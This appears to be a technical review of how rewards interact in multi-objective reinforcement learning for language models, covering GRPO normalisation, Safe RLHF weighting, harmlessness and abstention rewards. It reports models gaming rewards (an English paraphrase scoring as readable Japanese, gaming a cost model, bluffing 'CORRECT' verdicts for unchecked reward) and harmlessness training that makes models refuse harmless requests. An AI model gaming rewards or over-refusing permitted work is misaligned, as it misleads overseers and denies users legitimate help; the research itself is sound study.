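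The measured drop in accuracy was small, but GRPO had trained the model to game the readability objective, and some of its output was no longer Japanese. Given a passage about technology and working from home, the model wrote a simple English paraphrase, which contained no difficult Japanese words and scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. A model trained with per-reward normalisation wrote a clumsy but genuine Japanese translation, which scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy. When the two scores are simply added, the English paraphrase gets 1.56 and the Japanese translation gets 1.09.

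The spread of the two scores helps explain this. For the original Llama model, the standard deviation of readability was 2.4 to 3.4 times that of accuracy, depending on the type of text. If the spread within groups is similar, a correlation of about −0.3 or −0.4 between the rewards is enough to make accuracy fall instead of rise. Ichihara and colleagues observed a negative correlation on this task during a run with per-reward normalisation.

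Readability crowded out accuracy more when GRPO used larger groups. Raising the number of rollouts per group from two to six for Sarashina, a Japanese model, increased GRPO's readability score from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowered its accuracy from 0.67 to 0.64. More rollouts would have averaged out noise, so this points to a real conflict between the rewards.

### Giving every reward the same spread

Per-reward normalisation replaces GRPO's advantage with

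$$A_j = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

When each reward is divided by its own standard deviation, multiplying a reward by a positive constant has no effect, because its standard deviation changes by the same factor. Ichihara and colleagues call this method MO-GRPO and set every weight to 1. Liu and colleagues allow other weights in their version, GDPO, and also normalise the resulting advantages over the whole batch so that they do not grow with the number of rewards. Without this second step, some of their runs failed to converge.

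The second theorem in *MO-GRPO* gives each reward's correlation with the new advantage. It follows from the formula for GRPO by setting every $w_k\sigma_k$ to 1:

$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{1 + \sum_{j \neq i}\rho_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l \rho_{kl}}}$$

The expression now contains only the correlations between rewards, not their standard deviations. If the $n$ rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two rewards and 0.33 for nine. A safety reward therefore still loses influence each time a team adds another equally weighted objective.

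For two rewards with correlation $\rho$, the formula reduces to $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. This is positive unless $\rho = -1$, so neither reward can correlate negatively with the advantage within a group. With three or more rewards, a negative correlation is possible. Suppose harmlessness has a correlation of −0.6 with both helpfulness and style, which have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Harmlessness then has a correlation of −0.16 with the advantage, even though all three rewards have the same spread and weight.

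In the translation runs, which had two rewards, per-reward normalisation stopped the decline in accuracy. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's translation to the original model's. Neither method used the win rate in training.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | Per-reward normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
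| Llama | Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Llama | Readability | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Llama | Win rate | 50% | 36% | 69% |
| Sarashina | Accuracy | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Sarashina | Readability | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Sarashina | Win rate | 50% | 66% | 77% |
| Qwen | Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | Readability | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | Win rate | 50% | 53% | 89% |

Only Sarashina clearly improved on both training rewards. Its accuracy of 0.69 almost matched the 0.70 it reached when trained on accuracy alone. The judge also preferred the version of Sarashina trained with GRPO to the original, even though the GRPO version had a lower accuracy score, so a fall in one reward does not always mean worse output overall.

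A similar experiment with Chinese suggests that the failure required both a flaw in one reward and enough influence for that reward to make the flaw worth exploiting. Before training, 15% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese. This rose to 69% under GRPO and fell to 6% under per-reward normalisation. Ichihara and colleagues then repaired the readability reward by adding a large penalty for text in other languages. GRPO's share of non-Chinese output dropped to 1%, and its win rate rose from 33% to 72%. Normalisation had also achieved a 72% win rate, with the flawed reward still in place.

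They also tried normalising each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated beforehand on older translation data. This prevented the problem almost as well, which supports the idea that the rewards' relative scale caused it. But they warn that fixed values may fit badly when the type of text changes.

When two objectives conflict strongly, balancing them may improve neither. In an instruction-following experiment, one reward came from a reward model that tends to favour long answers, and the other rewarded answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's score on the reward model from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. With normalisation the scores were 5.28 and 0.42, almost the same as before training. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome when both objectives matter, but it would not satisfy a team that needs to make a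 model safer.

### A format reward that had no effect

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call external software tools. The correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values match a reference. The format reward is 1 if the output contains the required fields in the right order and 0 otherwise. They used four rollouts per question and ran each method five times. The table shows the average results on a separate benchmark of tool calls.

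| Training | Correct format | Tool-calling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 18% |
| GRPO | 76% | 30% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0% | 29% |
| GDPO | 81% | 33% |

Without the division, the correctness reward rose as high in training as it did under GDPO, but the format reward stayed flat near its minimum, which shows that the format objective was swamped rather than saturated. A rising total would have hidden this, since correctness can add up to 6 points and format only 1.

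The difference in range alone does not explain the failure, because both versions of GRPO added the same rewards with the same ranges, and one of them ended at 76%. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability, which they think removing the division can introduce.

The difference in range may still have contributed by changing the balance between groups. Suppose that in one group all four rollouts are equally correct and only one has the right format. In another group, all four have the same format score, but two score 3 for correctness and two score −3. Without the division, the well-formatted rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 and the correct rollouts get 3. With the division, these become 1.73 and 1. Dropping the division thus greatly reduces the relative weight of the groups from which the model could learn the format. A run without the division but with correctness rescaled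 to 0–1 would help show whether range or instability matters more.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports how a model learned the same two objectives under standard GRPO. Correctness rose quickly and levelled off after 25 to 30 updates. Format stayed near zero until correctness had nearly stopped varying, and then improved. We would expect this order if correctness had been crowding out format, though format may also just take longer to learn. The order also suggests why dividing by the standard deviation of the total reward could matter so much. When correctness stops varying, that standard deviation shrinks, so dividing by it brings the remaining differences in format up to full strength.

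Dropping the division does not always do more harm than keeping it. In the Japanese translation runs, Llama's accuracy fell to 0.63 under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, and to 0.60 under GRPO.

*LightningRL* (2026) reports a related imbalance in training diffusion language models, which can generate several tokens at once. It combines an accuracy reward of 1 or −1 with a finer-grained reward for speed. Accuracy often dominated the plain sum, leaving many rollouts tied or nearly tied. Normalising each reward separately substantially reduced the share of pairs with almost equal advantages.

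Evidence is mixed on whether per-reward normalisation produces better models overall. Liu et al. found that GDPO beat GRPO on tool-calling accuracy at both 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On a later version of the same benchmark, He et al. found the same for the smaller model (33.8% against 32.6%), but the larger one did slightly worse with GDPO (35.6% against 36.3%). They argue that normalisation magnifies meaningless differences in objectives the model has already learned. In their example, fluctuations of 0.05 in a nearly saturated reward become normalised scores of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 for a real difference in the other reward.

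Normalisation also cannot help when a reward is the same for every rollout in a group. If a model gets the format right 5% of the time, more than four in five groups of four rollouts contain no correctly formatted response, and in those groups the format reward contributes nothing under either method. *SMOPD* (2026) identifies the general weakness that a reward the model seldom earns may vary too little within groups to influence training, even after normalisation.

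*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared GDPO and GRPO on programming with seven rewards. Averaged over four benchmarks, the two were within 0.2 percentage points for models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at 7 billion. Several of these rewards depend on one another, because a program must compile before it runs and run before it passes its tests. Rebalancing probably matters less when progress on one reward helps the others. The paper's own method did better than both at every size, even though it keeps the plain sum of rewards and changes only the number GRPO divides it by. Like the DVAO results, this shows that a method can improve average performance without giving a swamped objective a larger share within its group.

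### Why smaller weights made little difference

Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments use two rewards with the same range. One is 1 for a correct answer, the other is 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens, and both are otherwise 0. To make DeepSeek-R1-7B prioritize correctness, they kept the weight of the correctness reward at 1 and reduced the weight of the length reward. They then repeated the runs with a conditioned length reward, which is 1 only if the answer is also correct.

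The table shows the results under GRPO on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Before training, the model exceeded the length limit in 85.6% of its responses and solved 55.4% of the problems.

| Length weight | Too long, ordinary reward | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Too long, conditioned reward | Accuracy, conditioned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 50.2% | 29.2% | 53.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 51.2% | 38.3% | 55.5% |
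| 0.5 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 43.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 53.3% | 51.2% | 56.8% |

With the ordinary reward, halving the length weight hardly changed how often the model exceeded the length limit. Only a weight of 0.25 had a visible effect, and over-long responses remained rare even then. As the weight fell, AIME accuracy rose by about 3 points, but the model lost far less brevity than a fourfold cut would suggest.

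GRPO's normalization partly explains this. If every rollout in a group is wrong, their total rewards differ only because of the length reward. Reducing its weight from 1 to 0.25 shrinks these differences, but dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the change. On problems the model cannot solve, training therefore rewards short answers just as strongly at any weight above zero.

This cancellation does not explain the results under GDPO, which applies the weights after normalising each reward. Halving the length weight under GDPO also left over-long responses on AIME below 1%. Liu and colleagues conclude that when one objective is much easier than another, the model tends to maximise the easy one regardless of the weights. The same habit of shortening answers works on almost every problem, while finding the right answer takes a different approach each time. The length updates therefore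 probably reinforce one another across prompts, an effect that within-group variance does not capture.

An easy reward can also reach its maximum well before training ends. In a run with a smaller model, the length reward did so after about 100 of 500 updates. A smaller weight may delay that point without changing the final model. A team that halves a weight and sees no difference in the final model therefore cannot infer that the reward had no influence, because the reward may have been strong enough to reach its maximum at either weight.

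The conditioned reward made the weights much more effective. A wrong answer now gets no reward for being short, so groups without a correct answer no longer train the model to be brief. Under GRPO, each cut in the weight led to more over-long responses and higher accuracy. Under GDPO, the share of over-long responses rose from 12% to 32% when the weight fell from 1 to 0.75, then barely changed. GDPO solved 57.7% of the AIME problems with the conditioned reward at full weight, compared with 53.1% with the ordinary one.

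How strongly an objective shapes a model depends on how easy the objective is to learn as well as on its variance. Even when two rewards have the same range, the same weight and a similar initial spread, training can favor the one that is easier to learn.

### Interference without conflicting gradients

Per-reward normalisation still merges the objectives before the update, so *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* describes it as implicit weighting that lets conflicting objectives interfere. Lu and Jiang examined how widespread this interference is by comparing seven existing ways of combining objectives on three models: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The models learned to solve mathematics problems with three rewards, for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Simple rules scored each reward as 0 or 1.

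The seven methods included fixed weights, GradNorm, which adjusts the weights to balance the size of each objective's gradient, and the Lagrangian method, which maximises accuracy while setting minimum targets for conciseness and clarity. Each method suffered from interference on at least one model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, GradNorm soon sacrificed accuracy for conciseness and clarity, while the Lagrangian method preserved accuracy at the expense of the other two. On the instruction-tuned version, fixed weights also sacrificed accuracy. The main runs used a simpler algorithm than GRPO, without clipping, but runs with GRPO gave similar results.

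The usual test for conflicting objectives would have given no warning. It measures the cosine similarity between their gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal and negative when they oppose each other. In all three models, the similarities were mostly above zero and approached zero as training went on.

This is puzzling because if no two gradients oppose each other, a sufficiently small step along their weighted sum cannot make any objective worse. The decline could come from short periods of conflict, the optimiser's rescaling of the gradient, or differences between training and test problems. Gradients estimated from a few rollouts are also noisy, which tends to pull their measured similarity towards zero, so a similarity near zero is weak evidence that two objectives can safely share an update.

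The outcome also depended strongly on the model. Lu and Jiang report that Qwen3-1.7B-Base could improve on all three objectives under the same training procedures that caused interference in the other models. Their theoretical explanation is that training is more likely to stall at a solution that favours the easy objectives if the model gives the best response too little probability, but they do not test this cause separately. Reward weights that work for one model may therefore fail for its successor, even if the prompts and rewards stay the same.

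Lu and Jiang's method tests the covariance law more directly. During training, it measures each reward's covariance with the clipped advantage and raises the reward's weight whenever a running average of that covariance falls below a target. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this kept all three covariances positive, and the model maintained its accuracy while becoming clearer and more concise. The weight on accuracy grew far more than the others. The experiment supports using covariance to control the weights, but Lu and Jiang set a higher target for accuracy (0.15) than for the other two rewards (0.08), so some of the gain in accuracy may come from that choice.

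### Larger models and safety objectives

None of the language models in these experiments had more than about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Ichihara and colleagues repeated the Japanese translation task with two models near that upper limit and found milder effects. GRPO raised the readability of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.66 to 0.69 without reducing its accuracy. For Llama3-8B, readability rose from 0.89 to 0.92 and accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.57. But Llama3-8B started with a much higher readability score than the smaller Llama model, which left less room for improvement, so the comparison does not establish that larger models are less prone to the problem.

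These experiments also did not use safety objectives. Ichihara and colleagues warn that equal weights may be wrong when priorities differ, and give safety and style as an example. Of the rewards tested, length may be the closest parallel to harmlessness. A model can satisfy a length limit on almost any problem by writing less, and can satisfy many harmlessness rewards by refusing almost any request. If refusal is that easy to learn, a harmlessness reward may crowd out helpfulness even at a low weight.

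## Experiments with harmlessness rewards

A harmlessness reward differs from a length or format reward because only some requests are harmful, and the safest answer to many of those is a refusal. Direct evidence that other rewards can swamp harmlessness has to come from reinforcement learning runs in which harmful behaviour was still common and changed when the harmlessness reward had more or less influence. Tests of reward models alone, or of other kinds of training, give indirect evidence.

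### Fixed weights on harm

The clearest direct evidence is an early experiment by Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*. Their starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful responses to 53% of the prompts in their evaluation. Crowdworkers ranked its responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness and labelled each one safe or unsafe. The researchers then trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm, which gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. In one set of runs, they combined the two with a fixed weight $\nu$:

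$$R_\nu = R - \nu\, C$$

The paper tested seven fixed weights for harmlessness: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. With the two lowest, the model became more helpful at the expense of harmlessness. The three highest had the opposite effect. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided both extremes, but the improvements were smaller than with the paper's own method, which adjusts the weight during training.

Only the weight differed between runs, so harmlessness lost out at low weights because its share of the sum was small. A weight of 1 would produce the same sum as a weight of 0.01 if the cost model's scores were a hundred times closer together. A team would expect little from a weight of 0.01, but it could easily end up with scores that close together without noticing.

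The experiment has no case where a high weight had no effect. Such a case was unlikely with Alpaca-7B, because its responses were split almost evenly between harmless and harmful, and it often gave both kinds to the same prompt, so the cost varied a great deal. The same weights would give harmlessness less influence with a model that rarely or almost always gives harmful responses.

Dai and colleagues also tested combining helpfulness and harmlessness in the preference judgements, before the reward stage. Crowdworkers gave a single overall preference for each pair of responses, and the researchers trained on those preferences in the conventional way. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with separate judgements. Crowdworkers also agreed less often on overall preference (62% of the time) than on helpfulness (69%) or safety (67%), so noisier data may explain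 part of the difference.

### A weight that adjusts itself

Safe RLHF sets a limit on harm and lets training find the weight. It maximises average helpfulness $J_R$ on the condition that $J_C$, the average cost plus a constant that makes the limit stricter or looser, does not exceed zero. The Lagrangian method turns this into a single problem:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

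The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight on harm. Training alternates between updating the model with $\lambda$ held fixed and updating $\lambda$. Since $\lambda$ multiplies $J_C$ and the inner problem is a maximisation, $\lambda$ grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks once it is below. For example, with a step size of 0.1 and an average cost 2 points over the limit, $\lambda$ rises by 0.2. If helpfulness is swamping harmlessness, the cost stays high and $\lambda$ keeps growing, which gives harmlessness more influence.

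In comparisons judged by GPT-4, this method gave a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than any of the fixed weights. After three rounds of training, the share of responses that human labelers marked as harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human evaluators also rated the model much more helpful. But each round used new preference data, and from the second round on the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The comparison with fixed weights is therefore better evidence for the multiplier than the drop in harmful responses is.

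A growing multiplier cannot help on a prompt where every response is equally harmful, because it only magnifies differences between responses. The multiplier also relies on the cost model. If the language model learns to game the cost model, the measured cost falls and $\lambda$ shrinks while the harm continues. Lu and Jiang's runs with the Lagrangian method showed that setting a target does not always protect an objective.

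A small $\lambda$ late in training may simply mean that the model has met the limit on harm cost. Dai and colleagues report that in the third round, when the model was already fairly safe, their method mostly maintained harmlessness instead of increasing it. The method is designed to give the harm cost little influence once the model meets the limit.

### Rare harms behind a good average

The average cost can meet the limit while some responses remain very harmful. If 95 of 100 responses have a cost of −5 and the other five have a cost of 20, the average is −3.75. With a limit of zero, $\lambda$ would shrink even though one response in twenty is harmful.

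Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a safety margin to the average:

$$\operatorname{mean}(C) + K \operatorname{std}(C) \le \tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the limit, and $K$ shrinks as the number of sampled responses grows. After training, the method computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost using held-out prompts, and rejects the model if the bound exceeds the limit. In a single trial with five limits, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF met only the three loosest. The guarantee applies to the average cost, so it protects more against an estimate that is too low by chance than against rare, severe harm.

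A later method compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, in effect sort the costs of each model's responses and compare them rank by rank. Their constraint is

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q),\, 0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

where $Q(q)$ is the cost that a fraction $q$ of a model's responses do not exceed, $w(q)$ sets how much each part of the distribution counts, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. One version, based on a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR), counts only the most harmful responses. If it counted the worst 5% in the example above, it would register a cost of 20 where the average shows −3.75.

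They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven versions of $w$. According to the cost model, 97% of responses were safe with the CVaR version and 93% with Safe RLHF. Two other versions did worse than Safe RLHF, at 92% and 88%. The CVaR model scored lower on helpfulness than the Safe RLHF model. It also had a higher average cost, so which model looks safer can depend on the statistic used.

The same cost model had guided the training, so a separate test on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, is more informative. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR model less harmful than the Safe RLHF model in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, and rated the rest as ties. This difference is small given the variation between training runs. These results are indirect evidence about swamping, because they show that a constraint on the average can miss rare harms, but not that helpfulness had outweighed those harms.

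### Stopping one score from buying off another

Even when two rewards have suitable weights, a plain sum lets a very high score on one make up for a poor score on the other. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, change each reward before adding it:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

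The reference score $r_i^{\mathrm{ref}}$ belongs to a response that is good enough on objective $i$. For a reward model trained on human choices, $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the estimated probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference. If the judgements on different objectives are independent for a given response, the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the response is good enough on all of them.

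The paper gives an example with two responses, which could be a careful and a reckless answer to the same request:

| Response | Probability of being helpful enough | Probability of being harmless enough | Sum of raw scores | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Reckless | 0.99 | 0.45 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The reckless answer's extra helpfulness exactly cancels its lack of harmlessness, so the raw scores are tied and training on them would favour neither answer. With the transformed scores and a KL coefficient of 1, training multiplies the odds of the careful answer over the reckless one by about 1.8.

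The transformation flattens high scores. The slope of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, which for the reckless answer is 0.01 on helpfulness and 0.55 on harmlessness. A small gain in its harmlessness score therefore counts 55 times as much as an equal gain in its helpfulness score. But the curve is almost straight well below the reference, so helpfulness can still dominate the sum if all the responses to a prompt are unhelpful and their helpfulness scores differ widely.

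Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness, and the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores as the reference for helpfulness. At every strength of KL penalty, models trained on the transformed sum improved more on the two objectives together, as judged by a separate evaluator model. Models trained on the raw sum usually did badly on one or the other. This is fairly direct evidence that the way rewards are combined can sacrifice an objective, although the transformation also reduces reward hacking, which may account for part of the gain.

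### A signal that weakens before reinforcement learning

Training one reward model on both objectives can weaken its harmlessness signal before the language model's first update. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's comparison data. They trained a third on only the helpfulness comparisons, a third on only the harmlessness comparisons, and a third on both.

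The tests below ask a reward model to score the better of two responses higher, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Test | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 96% | 0% | 42% |
| Declining requests that a model should not answer | 89% | 11% | 31% |
| Refusing offensive requests | 99% | 19% | 87% |
| Answering safe requests that sound dangerous | 6% | 91% | 64% |

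On dangerous requests, the mixed models preferred the wrong response more often than the right one. Reinforcement learning with such a reward would tend to make a model refuse these requests less often, and there would be no separate harmlessness weight that could be raised to correct this. But the mixed models were much better than the harmlessness models at recognising safe requests.

Tanwar and Atanasova summarise the loss with behavioural retention, which is the share of cases the mixed models got right among those that at least one of the two single-objective models got right. Retention was 62% on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. The comparison is demanding because one single-objective model nearly always favours refusing and the other nearly always favours answering, so between them they get most cases right, though not always for a good reason.

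Even when the mixed models ranked two responses correctly, their scores were closer to zero than those of the single-objective models. When the mixed score is added to other rewards, such as one for format, smaller differences between scores give it less influence on the total. If the mixed score is the only reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels a uniform reduction in the scores, so the reduction alone would not make safety training less effective.

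The paper traces the conflict to neurons involved in both objectives. The sets of neurons most active for helpfulness and for harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen sets. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off neurons specific to one objective lowered it by about 1 point at most. The researchers also copied the activity of the shared neurons from each single-objective model into the mixed model. The two sets of copied activity tended to push the mixed model's judgements in opposite directions on harmlessness tasks, but showed little sign of doing so on helpfulness tasks. All of this evidence is indirect because the study did not use the reward models to train a language model.

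Some developers split safety itself into several rules, such as protecting privacy and avoiding discrimination, and then have to decide how much each rule counts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, prove that if the weights are learned from human preferences, a rule that does not distinguish better responses from worse ones keeps a weight near zero. Let $\Delta_k$ be how much higher rule $k$ rates the preferred response than the rejected one, and let $G$ be the weighted sum of these differences over all the rules. Each pair of responses then changes the rule's weight in proportion to

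$$\sigma(-G)\,\Delta_k$$

If the rule is wrong as often as it is right, these changes cancel out, however widely its ratings vary. Li and colleagues consider this desirable. A reward's spread gives it influence once the weights are fixed, but when a model learns the weights, the spread gives it influence only by helping to predict human choices.

The same formula suggests that rules about rare harms risk gaining weight too slowly. Suppose one rule rates the two responses differently in only 1 pair in 1,000 but is always right, while another does so in half the pairs and is right in 60% of those. If both use ratings of 0 and 1, the average $\Delta_k$ is 0.001 for the first rule and 0.1 for the second, so the less accurate rule gains weight a hundred times faster at the start of training.

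The *ENCORE* method sets the weights without learning them, giving less weight to rules whose ratings have high entropy, meaning that they are spread more evenly over the possible values. Across ten safety rules, entropy correlated at −0.93 with accuracy in predicting human preferences. Weighting by entropy raised a reward model's accuracy on safety tests to 88.5%, from 85.5% with equal weights. But a rule with high entropy can still be useful, since evenly spread ratings could rank every pair correctly. A rule about rare harms would have low entropy and receive a large weight, but it would have little influence in reinforcement learning whenever its ratings did not vary.

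### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

Another way to prevent helpfulness from outweighing harmlessness is to never add the two rewards for the same response. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about a request before answering. Responses to harmful prompts received a safety reward, and responses to harmless prompts received a reward for completing the task. In both cases, a response in the wrong format received a reward of 0.

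In this experiment, the mix of prompts plays the role of the weights. Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% of a set of 2,000. A larger share made the model more resistant to attacks and more likely to refuse harmless requests. This is direct evidence that the influence of a safety reward depends on how many prompts it applies to. The same change had little effect on supervised training or on direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without sampling new ones during training.

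The share of harmful prompts still overstates the influence of safety if all the rollouts get the same reward on many of them. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, all the rollouts are safe on 900 of the harmful ones, and the rewards vary on each of the remaining prompts. Only 100 harmful prompts then contribute to the update, or 9% of the 1,100 that do.

### When harmlessness crowds out helpfulness

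The high weights in the Safe RLHF experiment showed that harmlessness can be the dominant objective. Kim and colleagues saw an extreme case in early runs that used only harmful prompts. The safety reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless requests too. Adding harmless prompts, including some that only sounded dangerous, and giving them their own reward reduced these refusals.

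*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines two rewards on harmless prompts while guarding against this failure. A refusal receives a penalty. Any other response receives a helpfulness score, normalised within its group, with negative scores replaced by zero. Without that floor, if the penalty for refusing were 1, an answer with a normalised score of −1.5 would receive less reward than a refusal, and the helpfulness reward would train the model to refuse.

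The method made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct much harder to manipulate, cutting the success rate of one set of attacks from 27% to 0.3%. In a test of excessive refusal, the share of harmless requests the model handled correctly also fell, from 96% to 93%, though it rose by about 2 percentage points in two smaller models. In an ablation, removing the helpfulness reward weakened general ability, and including it did not reduce safety. A helpfulness reward therefore need not crowd out harmlessness, at least when it applies only to harmless prompts.

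*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the conflict in both directions using DPO. The helpfulness column gives the share of comparisons that a model won against the starting model, so the starting model scores 50%.

| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 50.0% |
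| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Both together | 99.5% | 54.4% |

The evidence on swamping is indirect, since two of the runs each trained on only one objective and none used reinforcement learning. Those two runs do show that training on either objective alone can worsen performance on the other. For the run with both objectives, the researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt and always chose a safe one as the better example. Both measures ended above the starting model's, but helpfulness improved only about a quarter as much as when it was trained alone.

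## Experiments with honesty and abstention rewards

A reward program can compare an answer with a reference, but it cannot observe whether the model had good grounds for the answer, so experiments on honesty reward something easier to observe. Most reward a model for abstaining (saying "I don't know") when it would otherwise have to guess. Others reward it for giving a verdict with evidence that a program can check. Correctness rewards easily outweigh both of these rewards, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer.

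### When "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two rewards for factual questions. The right-or-wrong reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-valued reward differs only in giving 0 for abstaining, which is the same as adding a separate honesty reward of 1 for each abstention. The right-or-wrong reward in effect gives that honesty reward a weight of zero.

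Suppose a model responds to one question eight times. Two answers are correct, four are wrong, and two rollouts abstain. GRPO then computes these advantages:

| Rollouts | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.51 |
| Two abstaining | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Four wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the update discourages abstaining as much as answering wrongly. If none of the answers had been correct, all eight rewards would have been −1 and the group would have had no effect, so the advantage of abstaining is always negative or zero. With the three-valued reward, the abstentions in this group get a positive advantage because wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which puts the group's average reward below the 0 that abstentions receive.

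The covariance law gives the general rule. If a share $a$ of the rollouts for a question abstain, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\text{abstaining}, R) = a(1-a)\,\big(\bar{R}_{\text{abstain}} - \bar{R}_{\text{answer}}\big)$$

where $\bar{R}_{\text{abstain}}$ and $\bar{R}_{\text{answer}}$ are the average total rewards for abstaining and for answering. The factor $a(1-a)$ is the variance of abstaining, and it affects only how fast abstention changes. The direction depends on which choice earns more on average. If a fraction $p$ of the answers are correct, the difference in brackets is $-2p$ under the right-or-wrong reward, which is negative whenever the model has any chance of guessing correctly. With an honesty reward of $w$ for abstaining, the difference becomes $w - 2p$. The assigned weight thus sets how unsure the model must be before abstaining pays.

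As with the rarely earned format reward, changing the honesty reward's weight does not help in groups where that reward does not vary. If the model abstains in 1% of rollouts, about 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no abstention.

Wei and colleagues found that abstention quickly fell to nearly zero under the right-or-wrong reward, as the example suggests. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over four question-answering benchmarks, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

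| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 44% | 19% | 37% |

A team that tracked only accuracy would prefer the model in the second row. The three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 8 points and the rate of wrong answers by 29 points.

Wei and colleagues also found that abstention rose in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups with at least one correct answer. They describe the second kind of group as penalising abstention, but as the worked example shows, the penalty applies only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones.

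### A bluff that always pays

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies tasks in which a program can confirm the honest verdict but not the dishonest one. In one task, a model inspects a Python function and answers BUGGY or CORRECT. A BUGGY answer includes a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. Tests cannot prove that a function is correct. The reward is $b$ for every CORRECT answer, without any check, $r$ for BUGGY with a valid counterexample, and zero for BUGGY with an invalid one.

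On a buggy function, Bottman and Oblomkov call the answer CORRECT a bluff, and it always earns $b$. An honest attempt earns $r$ with probability $p$, the model's success rate at finding counterexamples. If $k$ of the $n$ rollouts in a group bluff, the expected advantages are

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr) \qquad\qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b)$$

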